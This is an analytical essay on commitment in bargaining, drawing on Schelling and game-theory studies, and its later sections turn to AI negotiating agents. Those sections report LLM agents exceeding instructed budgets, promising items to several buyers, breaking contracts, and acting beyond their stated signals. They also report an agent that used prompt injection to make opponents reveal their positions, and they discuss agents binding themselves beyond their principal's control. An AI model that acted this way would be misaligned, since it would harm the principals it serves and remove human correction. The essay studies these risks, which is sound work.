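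The assumption that both sides learn the cost also favors the flexible buyer. Without that knowledge, he might offer $15,500, be refused and then offer more. Sellers who foresee this will refuse the first offer even if they could accept it, so he ends up paying every seller a high price. Economists call this pattern Coasian, after Ronald Coase, who described it for a monopolist who cannot commit to a price. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who needs a veto player's approval, does not know what that player wants most, and cannot commit to later proposals. If both are patient, the veto player's private information can remove most of the proposer's bargaining power.

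Ali and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, the proposer can do as well as if he could commit. He first makes a proposal that only the veto players with little to gain will accept, and can then credibly press the others harder. This works because each veto player has a favourite outcome, so a proposal can suit some and go too far for others. By contrast, every house seller prefers more money, so the buyer cannot design an offer that only the most reluctant sellers would accept.

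### A limit instead of a price

Schelling's bet left the buyer free to pay less than $16,000. Such a limit can leave him better off than a fixed price when he is unsure of the seller's minimum. Suppose that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $15,000 to $20,000 and that, as in the example with the company boards, the two settle halfway between it and the buyer's limit. His best limit is then $18,333. He gains $1,667 on average, compared with $1,250 from either the best fixed price or haggling without a limit. A third of the sales fail, compared with half under the best fixed price. The advantage disappears if sellers can hold out for the limit, because it then works like a fixed price.

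The seller may also respond to a low limit by handing over less. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), which models the sale of information, treats a buyer's budget as a possible commitment. A tight budget normally only reduces the gain to be divided. But the buyer may profit from a budget that is below the price the seller could otherwise expect and above what the seller could get elsewhere. If the information is divisible, however, the seller responds by revealing only part of it.

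Suppose the information is worth $100 to the buyer and the seller could get $20 elsewhere, so an even split of the gains gives a price of $60. The buyer has a firm budget of $40 and hopes to gain $60. If the seller hands over only $60 worth of information for the $40, the buyer gains $20, half of the $40 he would have gained at a price of $60. A house is harder to divide, though the seller can still leave items such as the curtains out of the sale.

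### Subjects the mandate leaves out

A fixed position on one issue can prevent a trade that involves another issue. In an example from Schelling, two neighbours would each give up to 8 hours a week to have a scout troop. Being scoutmaster takes 10 hours, and one man has to do the whole job. Neither will do it alone, and Schelling doubts that one will compensate the other with cash or gardening. If they also want a football coach, and that job takes as long and is worth as much to them, each can take one job. Each then spends 10 hours and gets benefits he values at 16. A neighbour who has sworn never to spend more than 8 hours a week, or who will discuss only the scouts, cannot make this trade.

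Linking issues can also shift the gain from one side to the other without increasing it. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Each project has to be carried out by one party alone, and neither party can pay the other. If they discuss the projects separately, A can refuse both, since neither is worth its cost to him. B then does both and gains 2, while A gains 4. If B can threaten to abandon both projects unless A does one, A accepts, because he pays 3 for benefits worth 4. B's gain rises to 5 and A's falls to 1.

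A would therefore be better off with a representative who has no authority to discuss the two projects together. Schelling described the same protection in tariff talks. A government may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way on cheese and cars, but the threat is hard to use against delegates whose instructions cover only those two goods. A principal who writes a narrow mandate is assuming that the other side would use a wider agenda more for threats than for trades.

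### News during the talks

A mandate fixed in advance also can't reflect what the negotiator learns later. According to *Decision Flexibility* (2013), the chance to revise a choice is valuable only if a revision could lead to a better result than keeping the original. If a survey finds damp that lowers the house's value to the buyer by $1,000, to $19,000, he still wants it at $16,000, so being free to raise his limit would have been worth nothing.

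News about the seller is more dangerous. Suppose a rival may turn up and offer the seller $16,800. A flexible buyer can still expect to get the house for about $17,500, which beats the rival's offer, but a buyer who has bet on $16,000 loses it. The bet earns him $4,000 if no rival appears, compared with $2,500 from haggling, so it is worth making only if the chance of a rival is below 37.5%.

In a model by Calabuig and colleagues (2004), a seller can commit herself during the talks, and a deadline may then arrive without warning, leaving the two sides one last chance to agree. The two sides delay agreement only if revoking the commitment is expensive enough. The seller in this model always benefits from being able to commit, despite the risk of a sudden deadline.

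### Demands the other side cannot meet

A party that might face an impossible demand has a reason to make its limits known before the other side commits itself. Schelling noted that even the worst terms a party is free to accept are often far better for it than stalemate, so it may care more about preventing a misguided commitment than about getting good terms. He advised such a party to open with a modest position if it can prove the truth more easily than a false claim. Penalties for fraud help by making evidence such as a tax return more convincing.

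A seller whose mortgage prevents him from going below $16,500 should show the buyer the lender's letter early. The buyer should want to see it before he bets that he won't pay more than $16,000, because afterward he can only learn from it that he has lost the house. If sellers with high minimums can usually prove them, a seller who shows no proof probably has a lower minimum, so the buyer can commit to a low price with more confidence.

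The margin for error may be narrow even when the gain from a deal is large. Schelling mentions a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two homeowners. If both know this, one of them can commit to paying only $200 and the other will pay the rest. But if the ditch is worth only $700 to the other homeowner, the commitment prevents a project that would have given the two of them a net gain of $500.

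Some commitments end once they become impossible to satisfy. *Optimal value commitment in bilateral bargaining* (Britz 2013) models two impatient parties dividing a gain that shrinks with time. Before bargaining, one of them can commit to getting a certain amount, and the commitment binds only until the remaining gain is smaller than that amount. If the $5,000 gain from the house sale shrank by 10% a month, a buyer committed to getting $4,000 of it would be free after three months, when $3,645 was left. The parties could then still make a deal, and the mistaken commitment would have cost them about a quarter of the gain instead of all of it. A bet with a $5,000 forfeit would not expire this way, and a board's mandate would last until the board met to change it.

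### Committing before the size of the gain is known

The parties can also be unsure how much there is to divide. Güth and Ritzberger (1999), in *Preemption or Wait and See?*, let each party either commit to a demand before learning the amount or wait until both know it. In their model, committing early risks a breakdown if the amount turns out too small, but it is still the dominant choice when the uncertainty is small enough. With more uncertainty, the outcome depends on how the possible amounts are distributed and how much the parties dislike risk.

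A later paper on the same question, *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002), finds two equilibria when the uncertainty is small, and in each of them one party takes almost everything. To see why, suppose the gain from the house sale could be anything from $4,500 to $5,500. If the buyer demands $4,500 in advance and the seller waits, the buyer is certain to get $4,500 and the seller gets the rest, which averages $500. The seller cannot do better by making a commitment of his own. If he demanded $500 in advance too, the two demands would add up to more than the gain half the time, and his average gain would drop to $250.

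A little uncertainty does not determine who wins, because either party could be the one that commits. In the 2002 model, some commitment occurs in equilibrium even though it can cause a breakdown. With a weaker form of commitment, which determines only who makes the first offer, the outcome is approximately the more balanced Nash solution.

### Which kind of bargainer would spread

In Ellingsen's evolutionary model, bargainers are either obstinate or sophisticated. A sophisticated bargainer recognises how the opponent bargains, takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves, and splits evenly with another sophisticated bargainer.

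When the size of the gain is known, the even split survives because greedy demands fail against people who insist on half. Suppose a share f of the population insists on half and everyone else is flexible. Everyone then earns half of the gain. A newcomer who demands everything gets it from the flexible bargainers and nothing from the rest, so he averages 1 − f of the gain. If 70% insist on half, he averages 30% and nobody copies him, but if only 30% do, he averages 70% and others follow. The even split is safe as long as more than half of the population insists on it, so those who insist on half protect the flexible bargainers.

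The fair demand, half the average gain, works less well when the size of the gain is uncertain. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be $60 or $140, and people fix their demands before seeing it. Two people who both insist on $50 get nothing when the gain is $60 and $50 each when it is $140, so each earns $25 on average. A flexible person who meets one of them takes what is left, either $10 or $90, and averages $50. But when flexible people are common, demanding $60 earns more than demanding $50, because even the smaller gain covers it.

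| | Against someone who demands $60 | Against someone flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Demands $60 | $30 | $60 |
| Flexible | $40 | $50 |

Each type earns more against the other type than the other type's members earn against each other. The population settles when half demand $60 and half are flexible, and everybody earns $45 on average. No other fixed demand does as well. One meeting in eight ends without a deal because two greedy people meet when the gain is $60. This invented case matches Ellingsen's finding that in sufficiently noisy environments, sophisticated bargainers coexist with greedy obstinate ones and there is some conflict. Ellingsen explained in the 1995 version that "flexibility attracts greediness".

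When the gain is certain, the fair outcome may also be less secure than his model implies. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated 100 bargainers who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. Over 50,000 periods with only obstinate strategies, nearly everybody soon demanded half and kept doing so. When the simulation also allowed flexible bargainers, this norm repeatedly collapsed.

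In one run, flexible bargainers were able to replace many of the fair ones because they earned just as much. A few bargainers then began to demand everything, and did well until they had driven out everyone who would give way. After that, almost every meeting ended without a deal. The even split took nearly 10,000 periods to recover.

The damage from these collapses depended on how people learned. When bargainers all updated their strategies at once every 50 periods and copied the best of five others, average earnings were about 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a population that always agreed. When they instead copied the best of all 100, average earnings were 0.46, because the population abandoned failing demands faster.

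Both studies assume that bargainers can recognise each other's strategies, which real strangers often cannot. They also model whole populations, so their results don't establish what a particular buyer should do. They suggest, though, that he should make a fixed demand among people who usually give way, and keep his freedom to adapt among people who make large fixed demands.

### When binding pays

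Rasmusen models toughness as a choice that raises both a bargainer's share and the risk of breakdown. Commitment poses the same trade-off. A party gains by committing if the gain from its demand, multiplied by the chance that the other side accepts, exceeds its expected gain from open talks, which can also fail, plus any cost of making the commitment. In the house sale, the seller must accept the buyer's $16,000 limit more than 62.5% of the time for it to beat haggling that always succeeds. If one haggled sale in ten fails, the threshold falls to about 56%.

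That chance depends on four of Schelling's premises. The seller has to learn of the limit in time, be free to yield, be willing to accept, and have a minimum no higher than $16,000. If each is independently 90% likely, all four hold 66% of the time, and the buyer gains $2,624 on average, hardly more than from haggling. At 85% each, he gains $2,088 on average and should have stayed flexible. A milder demand might do better, since it leaves more room for a mistake about the seller's minimum and gives the seller less reason to refuse out of anger.

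It is hard to get evidence from real negotiations on the value of keeping discretion, because when talks fail, people seldom learn whether a deal was possible. The students in Jena knew the other side's limit, but a buyer who does not has to look for evidence about it or demand less.

As a rule of thumb, a party should bind itself only if it knows the other side's limit to within a small fraction of the gain at stake, expects to do poorly by negotiating without a fixed position, and has good reason to think the other side is still free to yield. The talks should also mostly concern one issue, with little chance of news that would change the other side's limit. Even then, the party should choose a position that leaves the other side a clear gain in the worst case it considers plausible, and it should stay flexible on every point the position does not need to cover.

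## How AI negotiators can be bound, and what has been observed

An AI negotiating agent is a language model that exchanges offers on behalf of a user, who is its principal. Its written instructions (the prompt) serve as its mandate. Some agents can also make payments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees' agents traded real belongings, and no human took part in the bargaining.

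Suppose the buyer of the house sends such an agent and wants the seller to believe it will pay no more than $16,000. Schelling's second and third premises require that the agent really cannot pay more, or would lose by doing so, and that the seller can find this out in time. Not all of the available methods meet both requirements.

| What binds the buyer's agent | Can it pay more than $16,000? | Can the seller check? |
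|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Yes, if it makes a mistake or the seller talks it round | No |
| Software that controls its offers and payments | No, but the buyer can change the software | Not usually |
| A smart contract with a forfeit | Yes, but the buyer loses the forfeit | Yes |
| Published instructions and code | Publishing them does not change what it can do | Partly |
| Software that demands a proof before each payment | No | Yes, for this agent only |
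| No way to contact the buyer | Only up to the limit it already has | Seldom |

An instruction is the weakest way to bind an AI negotiator. The model can still write "I accept" at $17,000, and any agent can claim a limit that the seller cannot see.

A company can bind an AI negotiator by not letting the language model decide the offers. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry loads. A formula calculates every offer, and the language model only puts it into words. The trucker's messages never reach the formula, so no argument can change its offers. But the broker's pricing system can change the formula's target during the talks, so the company keeps its flexibility even though the model has none. The trucker sees only the offers and cannot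 tell whether the agent is bound by a formula or just stubborn.

### Forfeits, published code and proofs

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions are met. The buyer could use one to hold $16,000 in escrow until the seller hands over the house. This proves that he can pay $16,000, but it doesn't prove that he won't pay $17,000. To bind himself, he would have to program something like Schelling's bet, with a $5,000 deposit that the contract destroys if the price exceeds $16,000. Because nobody receives the deposit, the seller cannot pay a third party to release him. But the program has to learn the true price from outside the blockchain, and the buyer could hide a higher price by paying the difference in cash.

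The buyer could instead publish the agent's instructions and code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces this idea to Tennenholtz's 2004 work on "program equilibrium", in which agents commit to source code and read each other's before they interact. The method has problems when nobody can fully inspect the code, or when its owner can change it afterwards. The first problem is severe for language models, because reading the prompt does not reveal what the model will do. Publishing might even hurt the buyer, because a seller with a copy of the agent could rehearse the negotiation hundreds of times and look for what makes the agent concede.

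*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a method that would meet both of Schelling's conditions. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do in the outside world. The parties write the contract in a formal language. Before each action, the Airlock works out what must be true for the action to respect the contract, and the agent must supply a mathematical proof of it. If the proof fails, the Airlock blocks the action. Both sides can use remote attestation to confirm beforehand which software is running, so they need not trust the machine's owner.

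In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most €2,000, including fees, with no hotel rated below 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. The expert that both sides appointed has not yet given the hotel a qualifying rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed, and it does not go through. A fraudulent email that asks for the family's passport fails for a similar reason. The method does not require the agent to be honest or careful.

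A clause limiting the house buyer's agent to $16,000 in total would also stop the seller from adding $1,500 for the curtains. But the guarantee covers only one agent under one contract. The buyer may have other money and other agents, and a seller who knows this can refuse the agent's offer and call the buyer directly. Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees mathematically but do not test how the Airlock affects a negotiation.

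An agent with no way to contact its principal resembles Schelling's agent whose board cannot meet. Liang and Xu point out that a round of bargaining between language models takes seconds, while human review and approval take longer. The talks may therefore be over before the buyer reads its agent's request for more money. But the seller can rarely verify that the agent has no way to contact the buyer.

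*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that companies are adopting for AI agents. These let an agent reach a service, pay for it, and show its identity and record of past behaviour. None of them lets the other side check whether the agent could pay more than it is offering, although that record might let the agent build a reputation for standing firm.

### Whether instructed limits hold

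Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier and a retailer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. Both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the older and cheaper models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6%, and the three strongest models never did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. But when the strongest models negotiated with one another, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the supplier.

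These agents had to calculate their limits, which for the retailer meant estimating its expected profit from uncertain demand. Retailers that overestimated their revenue made 79% of the bad deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their agents simple figures, a budget for buyers and the wholesale cost for sellers. The agents haggled over 50 real products, including cars and houses. Nine models played both roles, with budgets that ranged from well above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. They broke their limits at the following rates.

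| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

GPT-4o-mini was best at keeping to a budget stated in dollars and worst when it had to work out its own limit. The two experiments differ in other ways, and GPT-4o-mini closed few deals in the second, but a principal who wants a limit to hold should probably state it as a number.

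The breaches were concentrated in negotiations where keeping to a limit could mean losing the deal, which is when a commitment has to hold. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. When the budget was below the seller's cost, the only correct result was no deal, but Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost in this case, though it never did at any other budget.

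A commitment can work even if it occasionally fails. Suppose the house buyer's agent has a 2% chance of giving way to $17,500. If the seller had only one chance to insist on that price, and lost the sale whenever the agent stood firm, he would do better to accept $16,000, because insisting would pay only if the agent gave way more than 40% of the time. But a seller who can insist first and still accept $16,000 later loses little by trying. If he could start 30 fresh negotiations with the same agent, there would be about a 45% chance that it gave way at least once.

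An opponent may also find a way to make an AI negotiator break its commitment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions.

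### Promises that agents make to each other

An agent can also fail to keep a deal after making it. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents, each with a lowest selling price and a highest buying price. After 30 simulated days, one of five models took control of 20 agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and they did so more often when their instructions added sales targets and deadlines. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so only the agent's own care could prevent this. The study's six kinds of failure do not include breaches of the price limits, but the double promises are a reason to doubt that a newer model will keep its commitments without outside enforcement.

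*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient, and concludes that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives. Agents could write and enforce their own contracts, from a few lines of plain language to executable code, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes this as largely unexplored.

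An agent's announcements may be an equally poor guide to its actions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and Anthropic's Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, so an opponent that had learned to trust its signals early on would often have been misled later.

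### Firmness, price and lost deals

The freight experiments give the clearest measure of what firmness gains and loses. Nguyen and colleagues tested several concession schedules against scripted truckers, running 21,000 simulated negotiations for each schedule. They measured savings as the share of the price range that the broker kept, counting only successful negotiations. The last column below extends this to all loads by counting each failure as zero savings.

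| Broker's schedule | Talks that reached a deal | Savings per deal | Savings per load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes late | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Concedes steadily | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Concedes early | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |

The firm broker got better terms but closed fewer deals, and came out slightly ahead overall. But a lost load may cost the broker something extra, such as when a client takes its business elsewhere. If that cost is more than about 16% of the price range, conceding steadily does better, and above about 33%, conceding early does best.

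Much of the loss came from truckers who were also firm. One type barely moved from its opening price and walked away in round 8 unless the broker had gone 60% of the way up the range. Brokers on the late or steady schedule never reached a deal with this type, and those on the early schedule did 10.8% of the time.

When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the scripted truckers with language models told to behave the same way, the hardliners became much softer, and the share that reached a deal with the same broker rose from 4.4% to 52.9%. The comparison is rough because the prompts did not reproduce the scripts exactly, but it suggests that telling a model to be firm produces only moderate firmness. A language model that acted as the broker without the formula was not very consistent either. On average, it lowered its own earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation, although its target changed only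 once. Nobody had told it not to retreat.

Language models that negotiate with each other rarely fail to reach a deal, which makes holding firm less risky. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes them as offering concessions to get their proposals accepted. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain. As a buyer, it ended with an average of 67% of the gain against the other two strong models, and none of those talks failed. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer and earned more than the weaker GPT-5-mini, also without losing a deal.

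Vaccaro and colleagues studied how AI agents' negotiating style related to their results in about 120,000 negotiations, using a language model to score each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from each deal, and dominance had no clear effect on how often they reached one. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to set a walk-away threshold before the talks. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed, so having a limit did not prevent it from agreeing often.

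Firmness had larger drawbacks in other studies. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), a competitive style led to significantly worse results and a higher risk of litigation than compromise or collaboration. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini sellers made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models made many sales at low margins. GPT-4.1 avoided both extremes and earned the highest total profit.

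In that experiment, buyers with smaller budgets also got larger discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Part of this apparent Schelling effect is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal at a discount unless it breaks its limit. The rest seems to come from the buyers' own behaviour, since those with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller their budget. An agent may therefore stop haggling sooner if the user's instructions include his true reservation price.

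### A setting that the other side can see

None of these experiments gave one agent a price limit that the other could verify, so none tests Schelling's argument directly. Liang and Xu suggest that software which blocks unprofitable deals could serve as a credible commitment, but leave this to future research. A suitable test would compare agents with the same limit when it is hidden, when they only announce it, and when the other side can verify it.

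The closest evidence concerns patience. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gain would lose value each round. The buyer got 70.9% of the gain when it was the more patient side and 40.2% when the seller was, while theory predicts about 91% and 13%. The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part.

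The patience stated in an agent's instructions can differ from the principal's actual patience. With seven of the nine models, a seller who valued a dollar in the next round at 70 cents did best when the instructions put the value at 90 cents. This worked because the other agent accepted the figure as fact. Appearing more patient does not always help, since buyers often gained by appearing less patient than they were. Real opponents would also have reason to doubt any figure they could not check.

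### How language models respond to a fixed demand

A commitment works only if the other side yields when doing so is in its interest, which is the fifth premise. Early tests of language models as negotiators, such as those on the platform introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), included a version of the ultimatum game.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a fixed schedule of offers to find the lowest offer each of twelve models would accept. Only one model's threshold matched the one implied by its payoff from refusing. Three had no threshold, and one of these took 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 of its games. Two others refused nearly everything, even when any offer was better than nothing. A buyer who commits to $16,000 gains nothing against an agent that accepts every price, and he fails to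 get the house if the agent refuses every price.

Some models also fail to recognise a final offer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, weaker buyers with small budgets often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had clearly stated its minimum, neither accepting nor leaving until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

The game of chicken could show whether a model gives way to an opponent it can see is unable to swerve. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions of the game, one with ordinary stakes and one with a larger penalty for colliding. But both players choose at the same time, so neither can bind itself first and let the other see that it has.

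## Whether an AI agent should want less flexibility

A buyer might send an AI agent to negotiate for a house and limit its freedom to concede. Whether the limit helps him, and whether it helps him and the seller taken together, depends mostly on where it is set. The same is true of whether people would be better off if most agents had such limits.

The buyer would still pay up to $20,000, and the seller would still take as little as $15,000. The figures below assume that open haggling ends at $17,500 and that a seller faced with a lower limit accepts it. In the last column, the seller's agent has a matching limit of its own ($15,000, $17,500 or $19,000).

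| Highest price the buyer's agent can accept | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Each side's gain if the seller's agent has the matching limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $17,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The $20,000 limit is the buyer's reservation price, and it stops the agent from making a deal that is worse for the buyer than no deal. If the principals have their figures right, limits like this never block a sale that both sides want, even if every agent has one. A $16,000 limit is an aggressive demand. It helps the buyer if the seller's agent has no similar limit, but it adds nothing to the joint gain, and it prevents the sale if the seller's agent is equally firm. The $17,500 limit looks safe here only because both sides know both reservation prices and think an even split is fair.

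A limit that protects the buyer works better hidden, because a seller who learns that the agent can go up to $20,000 has a reason to ask for $20,000. An aggressive demand, however, works only if the seller can see it.

### What a limit protects against

A limit set in advance protects a principal from a more persuasive opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, were paid to prepare the topics and moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups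 of human persuaders.

These conversations were about public policy, and the people in them had no money at stake. They are weak evidence about whether one AI agent can talk another into a higher price. They are more relevant to a buyer who haggles with a seller's AI agent himself, or who has to approve each offer his own agent makes. If he fixes his limit before the conversation starts, the persuader has had no chance to influence it.

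The same experiments suggest a remedy that leaves the buyer his flexibility. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. A marketplace could limit negotiating agents in the same way, but this would remove only part of the danger, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as those debaters.

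Limits also protect against repeated probing. An agent that occasionally gives way will probably do so eventually if a seller keeps starting new negotiations, whereas software that blocks the payment will block it every time. Probing is a bigger problem for AI agents than for people, because a message that makes one copy overspend may work on every other copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people can run an agent's code many times on different inputs before dealing with it. They present this as a way to build trust, but a seller could also use it to search for weaknesses.

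A protective floor does not help when the seller knows that the agent is eager to settle. If the buyer's agent will take any price up to $20,000 rather than lose the house, the seller can ask for $19,900 and the floor will not prevent it. To resist, the agent must be willing to refuse some deals that would be better for the buyer than no deal. Current language models are weak here, as they rarely let a negotiation fail. Refusing such deals is risky, however, because both sides can lose the sale.

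### The race to commit first

Software may be able to bind itself much faster than people can. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this could lead to disaster among agents he called consequentialists, which choose only by expected results and ignore how their options came about. He called them "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat when giving in has the better result, and "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in.

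Among agents that can bind themselves, the one that commits first gets its way. An agent that learns of its opponent's commitment will adapt to it, so it does better to commit before it looks, and clock time matters little. All of them would benefit from learning more about each other and the world before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. They may therefore make permanent commitments before they know enough to choose good ones.

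Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anybody who tries to bully them, but that define bullying differently. One objects to demands above the Nash solution and the other to demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. Both standards are reasonable, but they conflict in the house sale if the buyer has only $17,000 in cash. The Nash solution is then $17,000, the nearest he can come to an even split. The seller can now gain at most $2,000, while the buyer could still gain $5,000 at a price of $15,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky price is about $16,430, which gives each of them 71% of their maximum gain. If the seller's agent insists on the first price and the buyer's agent on the second, each believes the other is a bully, and they lose a combined gain of $5,000 over a difference of $570.

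One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replied that a person cannot simply choose to become resolute for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code, and that AI systems may care less about their reputations. He described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

The argument depends heavily on how many agents are cowards in his sense, because an aggressive demand is profitable only if the other side usually yields. Agents trained on human writing may have picked up the human habit of refusing unfair offers, and two of the twelve models in the earlier test of minimum offers refused almost everything. In a population with many such agents, racing to commit would usually lose money. Nobody has measured how common such agents are among those people use, and training an agent to maximise profit may remove the habit.

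*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent need not rush to commit. It has to commit only before it examines the other side's commitment, and it can delay examining it while it thinks. The post also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the clash. Each side commits to a share of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond what that commitment leaves. It then destroys another half a percent of the pie from the other's share for every percent by which its own final share falls short of its commitment. If both demand the share d, each ends up with 2 − 3d.

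| Share that each side demands | Share that each side gets | Part of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 67% | 0% | 100% |

The additional half a percent penalizes greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a timid opponent, and would still get 49% from an opponent who demanded 51%. Small misjudgments now waste little of the pie, although most of it is still wasted if both sides demand 60%.

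Three days after claiming a 75% chance that the solution works, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might benefit from an exception that lets it yield to any opponent that became immovable before that opponent could have known about the exception. Yielding in these cases seems to have no downside, since the exception cannot have encouraged those opponents. But if agents reason this way, they can again gain by becoming immovable early, before learning of the exception, so the race to do so resumes.

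Letting agents read each other's code does not clearly help. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments, but might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Copies on both sides

A buyer and a seller may both use agents that run on the same model. If each asks it for the best share of the gain to insist on, they may get the same answer. If the answer is half, they can agree on a price. If it is 60%, the buyer's agent will pay no more than $17,000, the seller's agent will take no less than $18,000, and the sale fails.

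Identical reasoning makes such clashes more frequent. Unrelated parties who each bind themselves with probability q clash with probability q², while perfect copies clash with probability q. If a model recommends demanding 60% in one case out of ten, and a milder demand otherwise, unrelated negotiators clash in 1% of sales and perfect copies in 10%. Real copies are less alike because their instructions differ and their output is partly random. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk, but researchers still have to measure how often copies make the same price demand.

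A model that knows it is bargaining with a copy of itself has good reason to ask for exactly half, since the copy will probably match any larger demand. This only works if the model can recognise the copy and the two agree on what they are dividing.

### Limits that the principal can lift

The buyer might set the $16,000 limit himself and remain able to raise it, or his agent might sign a contract with a forfeit or alter its own code so that nobody can change the limit. The seller sees the same refusal either way. The difference matters a great deal to the buyer, because in the second case the agent has made a choice that belonged to him. If it has misunderstood his wishes, he has no way to correct it.

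Hammond and colleagues argue that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. As a warning, they cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The system supported deterrence because it was hard to stop, but that would also have made it hard to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

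A principal who can intervene can also be pressured to do so. The seller's agent can ask the buyer to lift the limit, and the seller loses nothing by asking. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the seller's minimum is $15,000 and a 20% chance that it is $16,500. If the buyer lifts the limit, he and the seller haggle and split the gain evenly. If he refuses, a seller whose minimum is $15,000 accepts $16,000.

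| Who can lift the $16,000 limit | Buyer's average gain | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3,200 | 20% |
| The buyer, who lifts it only for sellers who need more | $3,550 | 0% |
| The buyer, who also lifts it for half of the other sellers | $2,950 | 0% |
| The buyer, who lifts it for everyone who asks | $2,350 | 0% |

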